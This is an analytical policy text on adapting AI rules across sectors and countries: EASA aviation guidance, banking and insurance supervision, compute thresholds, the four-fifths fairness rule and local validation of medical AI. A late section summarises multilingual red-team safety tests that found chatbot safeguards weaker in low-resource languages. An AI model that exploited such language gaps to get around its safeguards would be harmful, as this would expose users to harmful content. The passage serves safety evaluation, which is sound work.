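A collision-avoidance system for drones takes the Section B route. It needs no conformity assessment under the AI Act, because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and national aviation authorities decide whether it is safe. Engineers have built experimental neural networks for one such system, ACAS Xu, which tells an unmanned aircraft whether to turn and how sharply. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) uses these networks to explain EASA's guidance. Under this guidance, the developer must define the conditions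 in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent them, quantify how well the network will perform on new data, and show that it behaves stably even in rare situations.

Ordinary testing can't establish all of this, because no finite set of tests covers every possible encounter between two aircraft. So researchers have written programs that try to prove properties of a network, for example that it never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They used one of the first such programs, Reluplex, to check ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks.

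EASA also wants evidence that the data leave no gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the operating conditions into small boxes and checking each one. If the developer splits each measurement into ten ranges, a system with five measurements has 100,000 boxes, which a simulator could fill with data, but one with 20 has 10^20, too many for any simulator. Although the AI Act barely applies to the indirect route, this route can therefore be technically harder than the direct one.

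### Aviation rewrites the requirements

Aviation already had strict rules for software, but they suit neural networks badly. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that the main standard, DO-178C, calls for engineers to trace every requirement to a piece of code and back again. A neural network's behaviour comes from training and millions of numerical weights, and engineers can't identify which weights carry out a given requirement. The paper also suggests that such networks don't give the same output for the same input, which is usually wrong for a network that stops learning before use, but the tracing problem remains. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, was aiming to finish ED-324, the first aviation standard dedicated to AI, in December 2026.

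EASA therefore had to adapt both the AI Act and its own tradition. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that in November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal on AI trustworthiness, and opened a three-month consultation. EASA describes the proposal as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The proposal keeps most of the substance of those requirements, including data quality, records, human oversight, robustness and attention to bias. But while the AI Act classifies systems by their purpose, EASA classifies them first by how much authority they have and then by how badly a failure could affect safety. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work together with one, and Level 3 systems make decisions themselves.

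EASA is also stricter than the AI Act on systems that keep learning after sale. The Act allows this for high-risk systems, with safeguards. EASA said in *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale article in the aviation training press, that it would not permit this in certified environments. Developers would have to retrain the system offline and introduce each new version through a documented change process. EASA would also initially limit how safety-critical an AI system's job could be.

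The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that regulators should certify AI to the same standard as any other aircraft system. It considers AI unsuitable for safety-critical work if nobody can follow its reasoning. This objection is strongest for systems that act faster than a pilot can check them. It is weaker for a collision-avoidance network with a few measured inputs, because engineers may be able to prove more about its behaviour than about a pilot's.

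The proposal is the first of two. The second is meant to connect the general AI specifications to existing aviation rules. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists 17 sets of these rules that the agency intends to amend, from airworthiness to air traffic control. The second proposal had not appeared in EASA's public list, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, by the end of May 2026. EASA's technical work is moving faster than its binding rules. EASA (2026) has already consulted on technical guidance for Level 3 systems, including operations with no human present.

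### Banks and insurers

Annex I lists only product laws, so banking and insurance come under the AI Act through the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include credit scoring and pricing life and health insurance. A bank can meet much of the Act's duty to have a quality management system by following the governance rules that already bind it under financial law, and it can keep the required logs with its other records. Financial supervisors normally enforce the Act against the firms they already oversee.

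The European Banking Authority (EBA) compared the AI Act with EU banking and payments law and found no significant contradictions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector* (2025). It saw no immediate need to write new guidelines or revise existing ones. Its plans for 2026 and 2027 mainly concern cooperation between supervisors.

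That result is reassuring for banks, but two laws can be compatible and still protect different people. Banking law mainly aims to ensure that banks can survive their losses. A credit model that predicts defaults well serves that aim even if it wrongly refuses many applicants from one group. The AI Act is supposed to protect those applicants, and a supervisor who treats a sound banking model as proof of compliance with the Act would miss this difference.

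In its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) tells national supervisors how to apply existing insurance law to AI systems that the AI Act mostly does not regulate, such as those that price car insurance, handle claims or detect fraud. An insurer should first assess how much a system could affect customers and the firm itself, then choose safeguards in proportion. The safeguards fall under six headings: fairness, data governance, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The AI Act also requires most of these for high-risk systems.

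EIOPA says it is creating no new requirements and not extending the AI Act's high-risk duties to other systems. Insurance Europe (2025), the insurers' trade association, warned that supervisors might treat the draft's expectations as binding. Both have a point. EIOPA's legal basis is older insurance law, and it expects very little for systems that hardly affect customers. But an insurer whose supervisor follows the opinion may end up doing a smaller version of what the Act requires elsewhere. Ideas from the Act can enter a sector this way without any legislature voting on them.

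EIOPA also advises that if a vendor won't disclose its system's data or methods, the insurer using the system should negotiate contract terms, commission an outside audit or test the system itself.

| Body | What it kept from the AI Act | What it changed | What it left to existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | Data quality, records, human oversight, robustness | Sorts systems by their authority; bars learning in service | Certification by aviation authorities |
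| EBA | The duties for credit scoring | Nothing so far | Much of quality management and record-keeping, as the Act itself allows |
| EIOPA | The definition of AI and most of the safeguards | Scales each safeguard to the system's likely effect | The legal duties themselves, which come from insurance law |

### Machinery moves to the indirect route

Makers of industrial robots and other machinery faced overlapping rules, because EU legislators had passed a new machinery regulation only a year before the AI Act. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the original plan for the 2026 amendments, proposed amending only the AI Act and the aviation regulation. The final text adopted by Parliament and the member states also moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

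Under this change, machinery will still face requirements for high-risk AI, which the Commission must add to the machinery regulation. They must apply by 2 August 2028, the same date as the AI Act's duties for other products. Until dedicated machinery standards exist, manufacturers can rely on the standards written for the AI Act. The Department for the Economy (2026) in Northern Ireland, where many EU product rules still apply, expects the change to affect how companies prove that AI-enabled machines are safe, but not to create immediate new duties for all machinery.

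The law binds the Commission more tightly on machinery than on aviation. For aviation, the AI Act's requirements "shall be taken into account", and there is no deadline for new rules. For machinery, the Commission must ensure that the new rules reflect the Act's requirements on the system itself, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. This list doesn't include the duties of deployers, so most of the obligations of a factory that uses a robot will come from workplace safety law.

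The amendments also reduced the burden on products that stayed in Section A. They allow the Commission to switch off duties that duplicate a product's own law, which it must do by August 2027, and they narrow the meaning of "safety component". Software that shortens waiting times for a lift, for example, no longer counts if its failure would endanger nobody, though software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger still does.

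Medical devices may be the next to move to Section B. The Commission proposed this in December 2025 as part of a wider reform of device law, but the July 2026 amendments left them in Section A, so any move now depends on that separate reform. Device makers have a reasonable case for the move, since they already need clinical evidence and an outside assessment. But device law was not designed to detect every harm the AI Act covers. A diagnostic tool might be accurate on average and still miss more disease in patients with darker skin, and an assessor who checks only average accuracy would approve it.

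### Adaptation so far, with a way to fail

These sectors have mostly adapted the AI Act's requirements. None has repealed them, and EASA has put a lot of work into making them usable. Moving a duty into a sector's own law can make it more effective, because an aviation inspector knows how to check an aircraft component and has the power to ground the aircraft.

Leaving a sector to write its own version of the AI Act's requirements could amount to rejecting them if the sector never does so. Drones and cars are already outside most of the Act, and a promise to take its requirements into account later does not protect the people they endanger. The amending regulation gives no date beyond "in due course" for including matching requirements in the sector laws. Machinery has a fixed date, so missing requirements there would be easier to notice and harder to excuse.

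A sector may also keep only the requirements that fit its traditional purpose. The Commission, for example, must put the new machinery requirements into an annex on health and safety. The annex can easily cover the risk that a robot hits some workers because its camera fails to recognise them. A robot that records how often each worker pauses is harder to cover there, although it may affect workers' rights more. The Commission must also keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and its draft requirements will be the first real evidence of how it handles such cases.

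### Approving changes before they happen

A regulator can also borrow rules from the same sector in another country, as medical regulators have done for AI products that change after approval. If every update needed a new application, a company might leave a known fault in place for months.

The FDA lets companies submit a *predetermined change control plan* with their application. Congress gave the plans a clear legal basis in December 2022. A plan describes the changes the company expects to make, the tests each change must pass, and the risks it could create. The maker of the brain-scan software might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner, and promise to release the update only if the software finds at least 95 percent of bleeds in 500 new scans, with no more false alarms than before. If the update passes, the company can release it without a new application. The plan does not allow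 the company to release an update that fails, or one that makes the software look for tumours as well.

In October 2023, the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly published five principles for these plans. A plan should cover specific and limited changes, reflect the risks, be based on evidence, be transparent to users, and apply throughout the product's life. Health Canada included such plans in its 2025 guidance for machine learning devices. The three regulators agreed on what a good plan contains but left each country to fit it into its own approval system, so none had to adopt another's procedure.

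The AI Act has a similar rule. If a system keeps learning after sale, it does not need a new conformity assessment for changes that its provider planned and documented at the first one. The FDA discussed advance change plans in 2019, two years before the Commission published its draft of the Act, but this does not prove that the drafters took the idea from the FDA.

The European rule applies well beyond medicine, to products that may not get the outside review that helps the American rule work. FDA staff read a company's plan for future changes and can refuse it. A company that sells a hiring tool in the EU usually carries out its own conformity assessment, so it approves its own list of future changes. This looks like what Dolowitz and Marsh call incomplete transfer, a cause of failed borrowing, because the plan has moved to a new setting without the outside reviewer. The risk is smaller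 for medical software because device law still provides an outside assessor.

### Relying on another regulator's decision

Medical regulators often use each other's assessments instead of copying each other's rules. The WHO distinguishes recognition from reliance, in which a regulator gives another's assessment significant weight but makes its own decision. Since January 2024, the UK's MHRA has offered a faster route for medicines already approved by regulators such as the FDA, the EU's authorities or Health Canada. It aims to decide the simplest cases within 60 days. The MHRA calls this route an international recognition procedure, but the agency can still refuse a medicine, so the route is closer to what the WHO calls reliance. Singapore similarly offers shorter reviews of medical devices that certain foreign regulators have approved.

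Relying on a foreign regulator's approval saves a small regulator from repeating work that a larger one has done well. This suits medicines better than AI software, because approval of brain-scan software in one country doesn't show whether it works with another country's scanners and patients. A regulator could accept the foreign assessment of the software's design and still ask a few local hospitals to test it on their own scans.

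Aviation shows how badly recognition can fail. Countries generally rely on the authority in the country where an aircraft was designed, because few have enough engineers to examine a new airliner from scratch. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and regulators around the world largely accepted its work. The aircraft's new MCAS software could push the nose down repeatedly in response to a single faulty sensor. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people.

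The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that Boeing had not presented MCAS as a complete function in the documents it submitted, so the FAA could not judge it properly. Foreign regulators relied on the FAA's approval and repeated its mistake, and their acceptance seemed to confirm the FAA's judgment.

Copying American aviation law would not have protected those countries, because a small authority applying the same rules with fewer engineers would probably have missed MCAS too. Being able to act without waiting for the FAA did help. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and EASA grounded it a day later, both before the FAA. EASA then did its own review and cleared the modified aircraft in January 2021, about two months after the FAA.

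The 737 MAX is a warning for any country that is considering recognising European AI assessments. Where a provider has assessed its own system, a country that accepted the result would be relying on the company selling the system rather than on a European regulator. Recognition makes more sense for medical AI, where an independent assessor has looked at the product.

### Conditions behind the smoother transfers

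The sectors that had the least trouble taking in outside rules had regulators who already did similar work. Waller reports in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* that EASA published its second set of guidance on machine learning in March 2024, months before the AI Act became law. EASA could compare the Act's requirements with a method it had been developing for years. Device assessors likewise already had files, procedures and clinical experts in place. Berkowitz and colleagues would call both sectors familiar with what they imported.

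Regulators also took in outside AI rules more successfully when they could change the method but had to keep the aim. EASA sorts AI systems differently from the AI Act but still asks whether the data are good enough and whether a person can intervene. South Korea's ministry, by contrast, changed whom the law protects. A firm deadline also seems to help, though the machinery rules have not yet provided evidence of this.

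Regulators usually cooperated before they shared a rule. The FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices in 2021, two years before they agreed on change plans. The United States and Canada also belong to a programme with Australia, Brazil and Japan in which one audit of a device factory can serve all five countries. Their officials had learned how far to trust one another's judgment on ordinary devices before they had to make harder judgments about AI.

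These were favourable cases because nearly all the regulators were well funded, and the European ones share courts and legislation with the source of the rule. The smooth transfers have also mostly been of written rules not yet applied, since the AI Act's duties for regulated products have not begun. A health ministry with no device assessors could quickly copy the rule on change plans, but it would have no one to judge whether 500 scans are enough.

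## Whether thresholds and tests keep their meaning

A threshold or test may have a different effect in a new setting even when it is copied exactly, because its effect depends on the duties attached to it and on the people and products it is applied to.

### The same number in different laws

The American executive order of 2023 used its threshold of 10^26 operations only to trigger reports, not to require safer models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then, an American export rule had also used the threshold to identify "controlled models", as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast by GovAI, notes. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule too. California then used 10^26 in SB 53 to decide which developers must publish safety information.

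South Korea followed, and its government said in the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release from that November, that it had considered "the U.S." standard and compared California's figure with the EU's. The federal order had been revoked ten months earlier. An English translation of the release and a summary by the lawyer Andrew Eichen both give the unit as operations "per second", which turns an amount of computing into a speed. No computer comes close to that speed, so a developer who took the phrase literally would conclude that the law covered nobody.

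| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it does | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (revoked) | 10^26 | The developer reports to the federal government | A lower line of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The developer publishes safety information and reports critical incidents | Further duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
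| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 | The developer manages risks and sets up an incident response system | The model must also be state of the art and able to cause widespread, significant effects on life, safety or rights |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission presumes systemic risk | The provider can contest this, and the Commission can designate models below the line |

The deadlines attached to the number also differ. Eichen reports that South Korean guidelines give a developer 24 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives 15 days.

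Developers can estimate a model's training compute by multiplying six by its *parameters* (the adjustable values inside it) and by its training *tokens* (the fragments of text it learns from). For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to improve it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs:

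6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold but only 36 percent of the Californian and Korean one. The example is close to Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which the research group Epoch AI estimates at 3.8 × 10^25. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The same provider would have no duties under California's or South Korea's threshold. To reach 10^26, it would have to train a model of that size on about 42 trillion tokens.

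A regulator can check a declared compute figure against the hardware used. For example, 16,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 65 days, also perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research centre, recommends that developers report both estimates. Without such figures, outsiders have to guess. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from benchmark scores were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put many models on the wrong side of a threshold.

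### Who meets South Korea's conditions

Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met all three of South Korea's conditions. Months earlier, Asia Business Daily had reported that no model even reached the computing threshold. But Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26 operations and, much less confidently, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used 1.5 × 10^26.

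The two extra conditions could explain the difference. Grok-3 was almost a year old when the law took effect, so officials might no longer have considered it state of the art. But age wouldn't exclude its newer competitors, and at least some of those probably used as much computing. The government's belief looks doubtful, though few developers publish enough information to settle the matter.

The EU and South Korean rules on modified models also look more alike than they are. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. South Korea's guidelines also use a third, but of the model's parameters. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training, can change every parameter and typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute, according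 to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A company could therefore take on the developer's duties in South Korea for a modification that falls far below the EU threshold.

### Whether computing still tracks risk

Regulators based thresholds on training compute because developers know it before release and because more compute has generally produced more capable models. Epoch AI still considers it a useful proxy for capability. Erben and colleagues broadly agree but find the link has weakened, partly because models now gain ability from techniques applied after the main training run and from extra compute used while answering questions. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked American one counts compute during use. He would keep thresholds as a first screen but not rely on them alone.

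Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less computing each year, so a regulator that wants to keep catching models of a given ability has to lower the threshold. A regulator that wants to examine only the most advanced models has to raise it, because developers keep using more computing. Erben and colleagues prefer the second aim and recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, reviewing it twice a year and using it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

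The AI Office's staffing supports their case. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 by about mid-2025, and GovAI forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. If the office kept its 40 safety staff and all those models reached Europe, each person would have roughly three to eight models to watch. But France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) described a revision as tentatively scheduled for 2026, but the Commission had not committed to one by April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

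A higher threshold would miss more specialised models. ESM3, which designs proteins, was trained with about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should designate it anyway because of its biological capabilities. The American order would have covered ESM3 through its separate threshold of 10^23 for biological models. California and South Korea copied the order's general threshold but not the biological one, which is an incomplete transfer in Dolowitz and Marsh's sense.

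Lowering the general threshold would not be a good solution. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the computing needed for several harmful uses of small models with that needed for ordinary research and business, and found so much overlap that a stricter limit would disrupt a lot of harmless work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds "imperfect proxies" because they favour what is easy to measure. Thresholds are still a reasonable way to find the largest developers, provided the regulator can also act on a dangerous model that falls below them.

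### The four-fifths rule in fairness software

One threshold for judging the fairness of hiring tools has spread well beyond its original setting. In 1978, American federal agencies adopted guidelines for employers under which they would generally treat a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group as evidence of "adverse impact" if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a hiring tool selects 60 men and 21 women for interview. The men's selection rate is 30 percent and the women's is 21 percent. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.7, which is below four-fifths (0.8), so an agency would probably look more closely. Selecting three more women would have raised the ratio to 0.8.

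Under the guidelines, the result is a reason to investigate. If an employer selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the women's selection rate is 0.6 of the men's, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.8, so the agencies allowed for small samples. They also said that a smaller gap could count as adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant. Even after a plaintiff proves adverse impact in court, the employer can defend the practice as necessary for the job, and the plaintiff can respond that a less harmful alternative existed.

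Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Michael McKenna and Jiahao Chen traced what happened to this guide in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022). Computer scientists took one part of the American law on disparate impact, turned it into a ratio and gave the ratio the name of the whole legal doctrine. Popular fairness toolkits then included the ratio. IBM's AI Fairness 360, for example, has a "disparate impact" metric that anyone can apply to any decision in any country.

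The software leaves out the legal steps around the 0.8 threshold and can make it look like a pass mark. An employer might then adjust scores by group until the tool passes. That could break the law in the United States, where Congress in 1991 banned adjusting employment test scores by race or sex.

The ratio can also mislead outside hiring. If a welfare office's fraud filter clears 98 percent of applicants from one group and 90 percent from another, the ratio is 0.92, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Yet the filter stops people in the second group five times as often as people in the first.

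American hiring software has carried these assumptions abroad. Javier Sánchez-Monedero, Lina Dencik and Lilian Edwards examined three hiring systems used in Britain in 2020 and found that the two American ones, HireVue and Pymetrics, addressed bias largely in terms of American law.

### Why the ratio fits India and the EU badly

An Indian employer could test a hiring tool for race and sex bias but not caste bias. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues, who interviewed 36 researchers and activists for *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), name caste and religion among the divisions that Western fairness work tends to overlook. Adding caste to the software would not be enough, because employers may have no reliable record of it, and asking applicants could expose them to the discrimination the test is meant to find.

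The legal meaning differs too. India reserves 15 percent of many central government posts for Scheduled Castes, groups that have historically suffered severe caste discrimination. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants belong to these groups, and they receive exactly 15 of 100 posts. The employer has met the quota. But their selection rate is 5 percent, compared with about 12 percent for everyone else, so the ratio is 0.41 and software applying the four-fifths rule reports a serious failure. The results differ because the quota fixes a share of the posts, while the four-fifths rule compares applicants' chances. Private employers in India generally have no such quota.

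EU law has no fixed ratio. It prohibits a neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at a "particular disadvantage", unless the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Its protected grounds include age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, which the American guidelines' four-fifths rule does not cover. The Colombian employer's tool that rejects older applicants could therefore pass an audit that checked only the groups the American rule covers.

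The Seymour-Smith case shows that European courts can find a disadvantage in a gap that passes the American four-fifths rule. A British rule let workers claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, which 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women had completed in 1985. The ratio is 0.89, well above the American threshold of 0.8. In 1999, the EU's Court of Justice said the gap did not appear large enough to show a disadvantage, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for years. The House of Lords then accepted by a majority that the two-year rule had put women at a disadvantage, though it found the rule justified. A British employer that relied on the American ratio would have had no warning of this disadvantage.

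### Safety tests in other languages

A safety test for a chatbot usually consists of harmful requests and a way to judge whether the model's responses are acceptable. A regulator can translate both, but a model that passes in English may do worse in another language, and the translated test may not measure the same thing.

In an early study published in 2023, Yue Deng and colleagues had people translate 315 English prompts into nine languages, then used them to test ChatGPT and GPT-4. When users asked ordinary questions without trying to defeat the safeguards, both models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little text on the web, such as Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, as in those with a lot, such as Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. If Vietnam and Kenya copied the same safety test and trusted the English result, they could therefore face quite different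 risks.

National AI safety institutes repeated the exercise on later models in 2025. Singapore led the work, with participants from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested the open-weight models Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to manipulation.

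The safeguards varied by language and by type of harm. Another language model judged the answers, and its agreement with human reviewers varied, so the scores were less reliable than they looked. A low score in Telugu might reflect weak safeguards, an awkward translation or a poor judge. The institutes recommended translations that fit the local culture, better tests of the judging model and clearer instructions for human reviewers. The results can't be applied to the models people use now, but the difficulties with translation and judging don't depend on a particular model.

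A perfectly translated test can still measure the wrong thing. *Global MMLU* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that 28 percent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark, required culturally specific knowledge. Of those that required geographical knowledge, 84.9 percent concerned North America or Europe. MMLU tests knowledge rather than safety, but a translated safety test could have the same defect, with many prompts about American racial slurs and none about caste.

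Researchers have done relatively little to fill these gaps. Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers on language model safety from 2020 to 2024 and found that even widely spoken languages other than English received little attention. Safety institutes ran another joint exercise in July 2025, on AI agents, but they mainly studied how to run such tests, so the results are a poor basis for comparing languages.

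### Medical AI at new hospitals

The clearest evidence that a test result may not hold in a new setting comes from hospitals, because doctors eventually learn which patients were ill. Epic, the American health records company, sold hundreds of hospitals a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

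Researchers measured how often Epic's model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it. Guessing would achieve 50 percent. Epic's documents reported between 76 and 83 percent, but in Michigan the figure was 63 percent. At the alert level the researchers examined, the model produced alerts for 6,971 stays. About one in eight of those patients (843) had sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 who did.

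Epic replied that hospitals needed to tune the model before using it. Tuning the alert level would change the number of false alarms, but it could not explain the drop from 76 percent or more to 63 percent, because that measure doesn't depend on the alert level. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the drop. In 2022, according to the health news site STAT, Epic released a new version and recommended training it on each hospital's own data before use.

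A 2022 review by Alice Yu and colleagues gives a better idea of how often accuracy falls than one notorious failure can. It covered 86 deep learning tools for reading medical images, all of which researchers had tested on outside data. Accuracy fell at least slightly for 81 percent of the tools and substantially for 24 percent. Most kept a good part of their accuracy, so foreign evidence is useful, but a hospital can't tell from it whether the tool it bought will be substantially less accurate there.

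Patrick Lyons and colleagues reported in 2023 that the performance of Epic's sepsis model varied considerably among nine hospitals in one American network, so a hospital cannot rely on a neighbour's results. In 2024, a Michigan study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues found that the model's score also depended on when the predictions were made. It scored 87 percent on predictions made throughout a patient's stay, but 62 percent on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The score fell to 53 percent on predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, which suggests that the model was relying partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A regulator that copies an accuracy requirement also has to specify when the prediction must be made.

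### What to check again, and what it costs

The formula for training compute doesn't need to be validated locally, because the arithmetic is the same everywhere. The adopting regulator does have to decide what the threshold is for, then check how many models it covers and whether its staff can examine them. This is mostly desk work, and a small team could repeat it twice a year if developers had to supply their compute figures.

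For a hiring test, the groups and the legal standard need local review, ideally by discrimination lawyers and people from the affected groups. The calculation takes little work, but collecting data on caste, ethnicity or disability is harder because it creates a sensitive file that someone could misuse. A regulator could avoid part of that problem by sending paired test applications, but only for traits that an application reveals.

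Language tests need native speakers. The 2025 exercise used roughly 600 prompts per language. If two people each spent three minutes on every answer, reviewing one model in one language would take 60 hours of work, plus the time to translate the prompts and write local ones. Kenya and Tanzania could share much of the cost of a Swahili test, though each would need to check local references and laws.

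Medical tools need validation at each hospital, or at least at each group of hospitals with similar patients and equipment. If two radiologists each check 200 brain scans with a bleed and 200 without, at five minutes a scan, the work takes about 67 hours in total. If the tool finds 90 percent of the bleeds, its true detection rate on similar scans is probably between 85 and 93 percent. Checking a sepsis model on 200 sepsis cases would require about 3,000 past stays at Michigan's sepsis rate, but staff could take them from existing records without putting any patient at risk.

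These are only the labour costs of a first check, and each important update to the tool can require another. A rural clinic may see fewer than 200 brain bleeds in several years. It would have to pool its scans with other clinics, which gives a less precise result for each clinic, or rely on the result from the most similar hospital and watch closely for mistakes.
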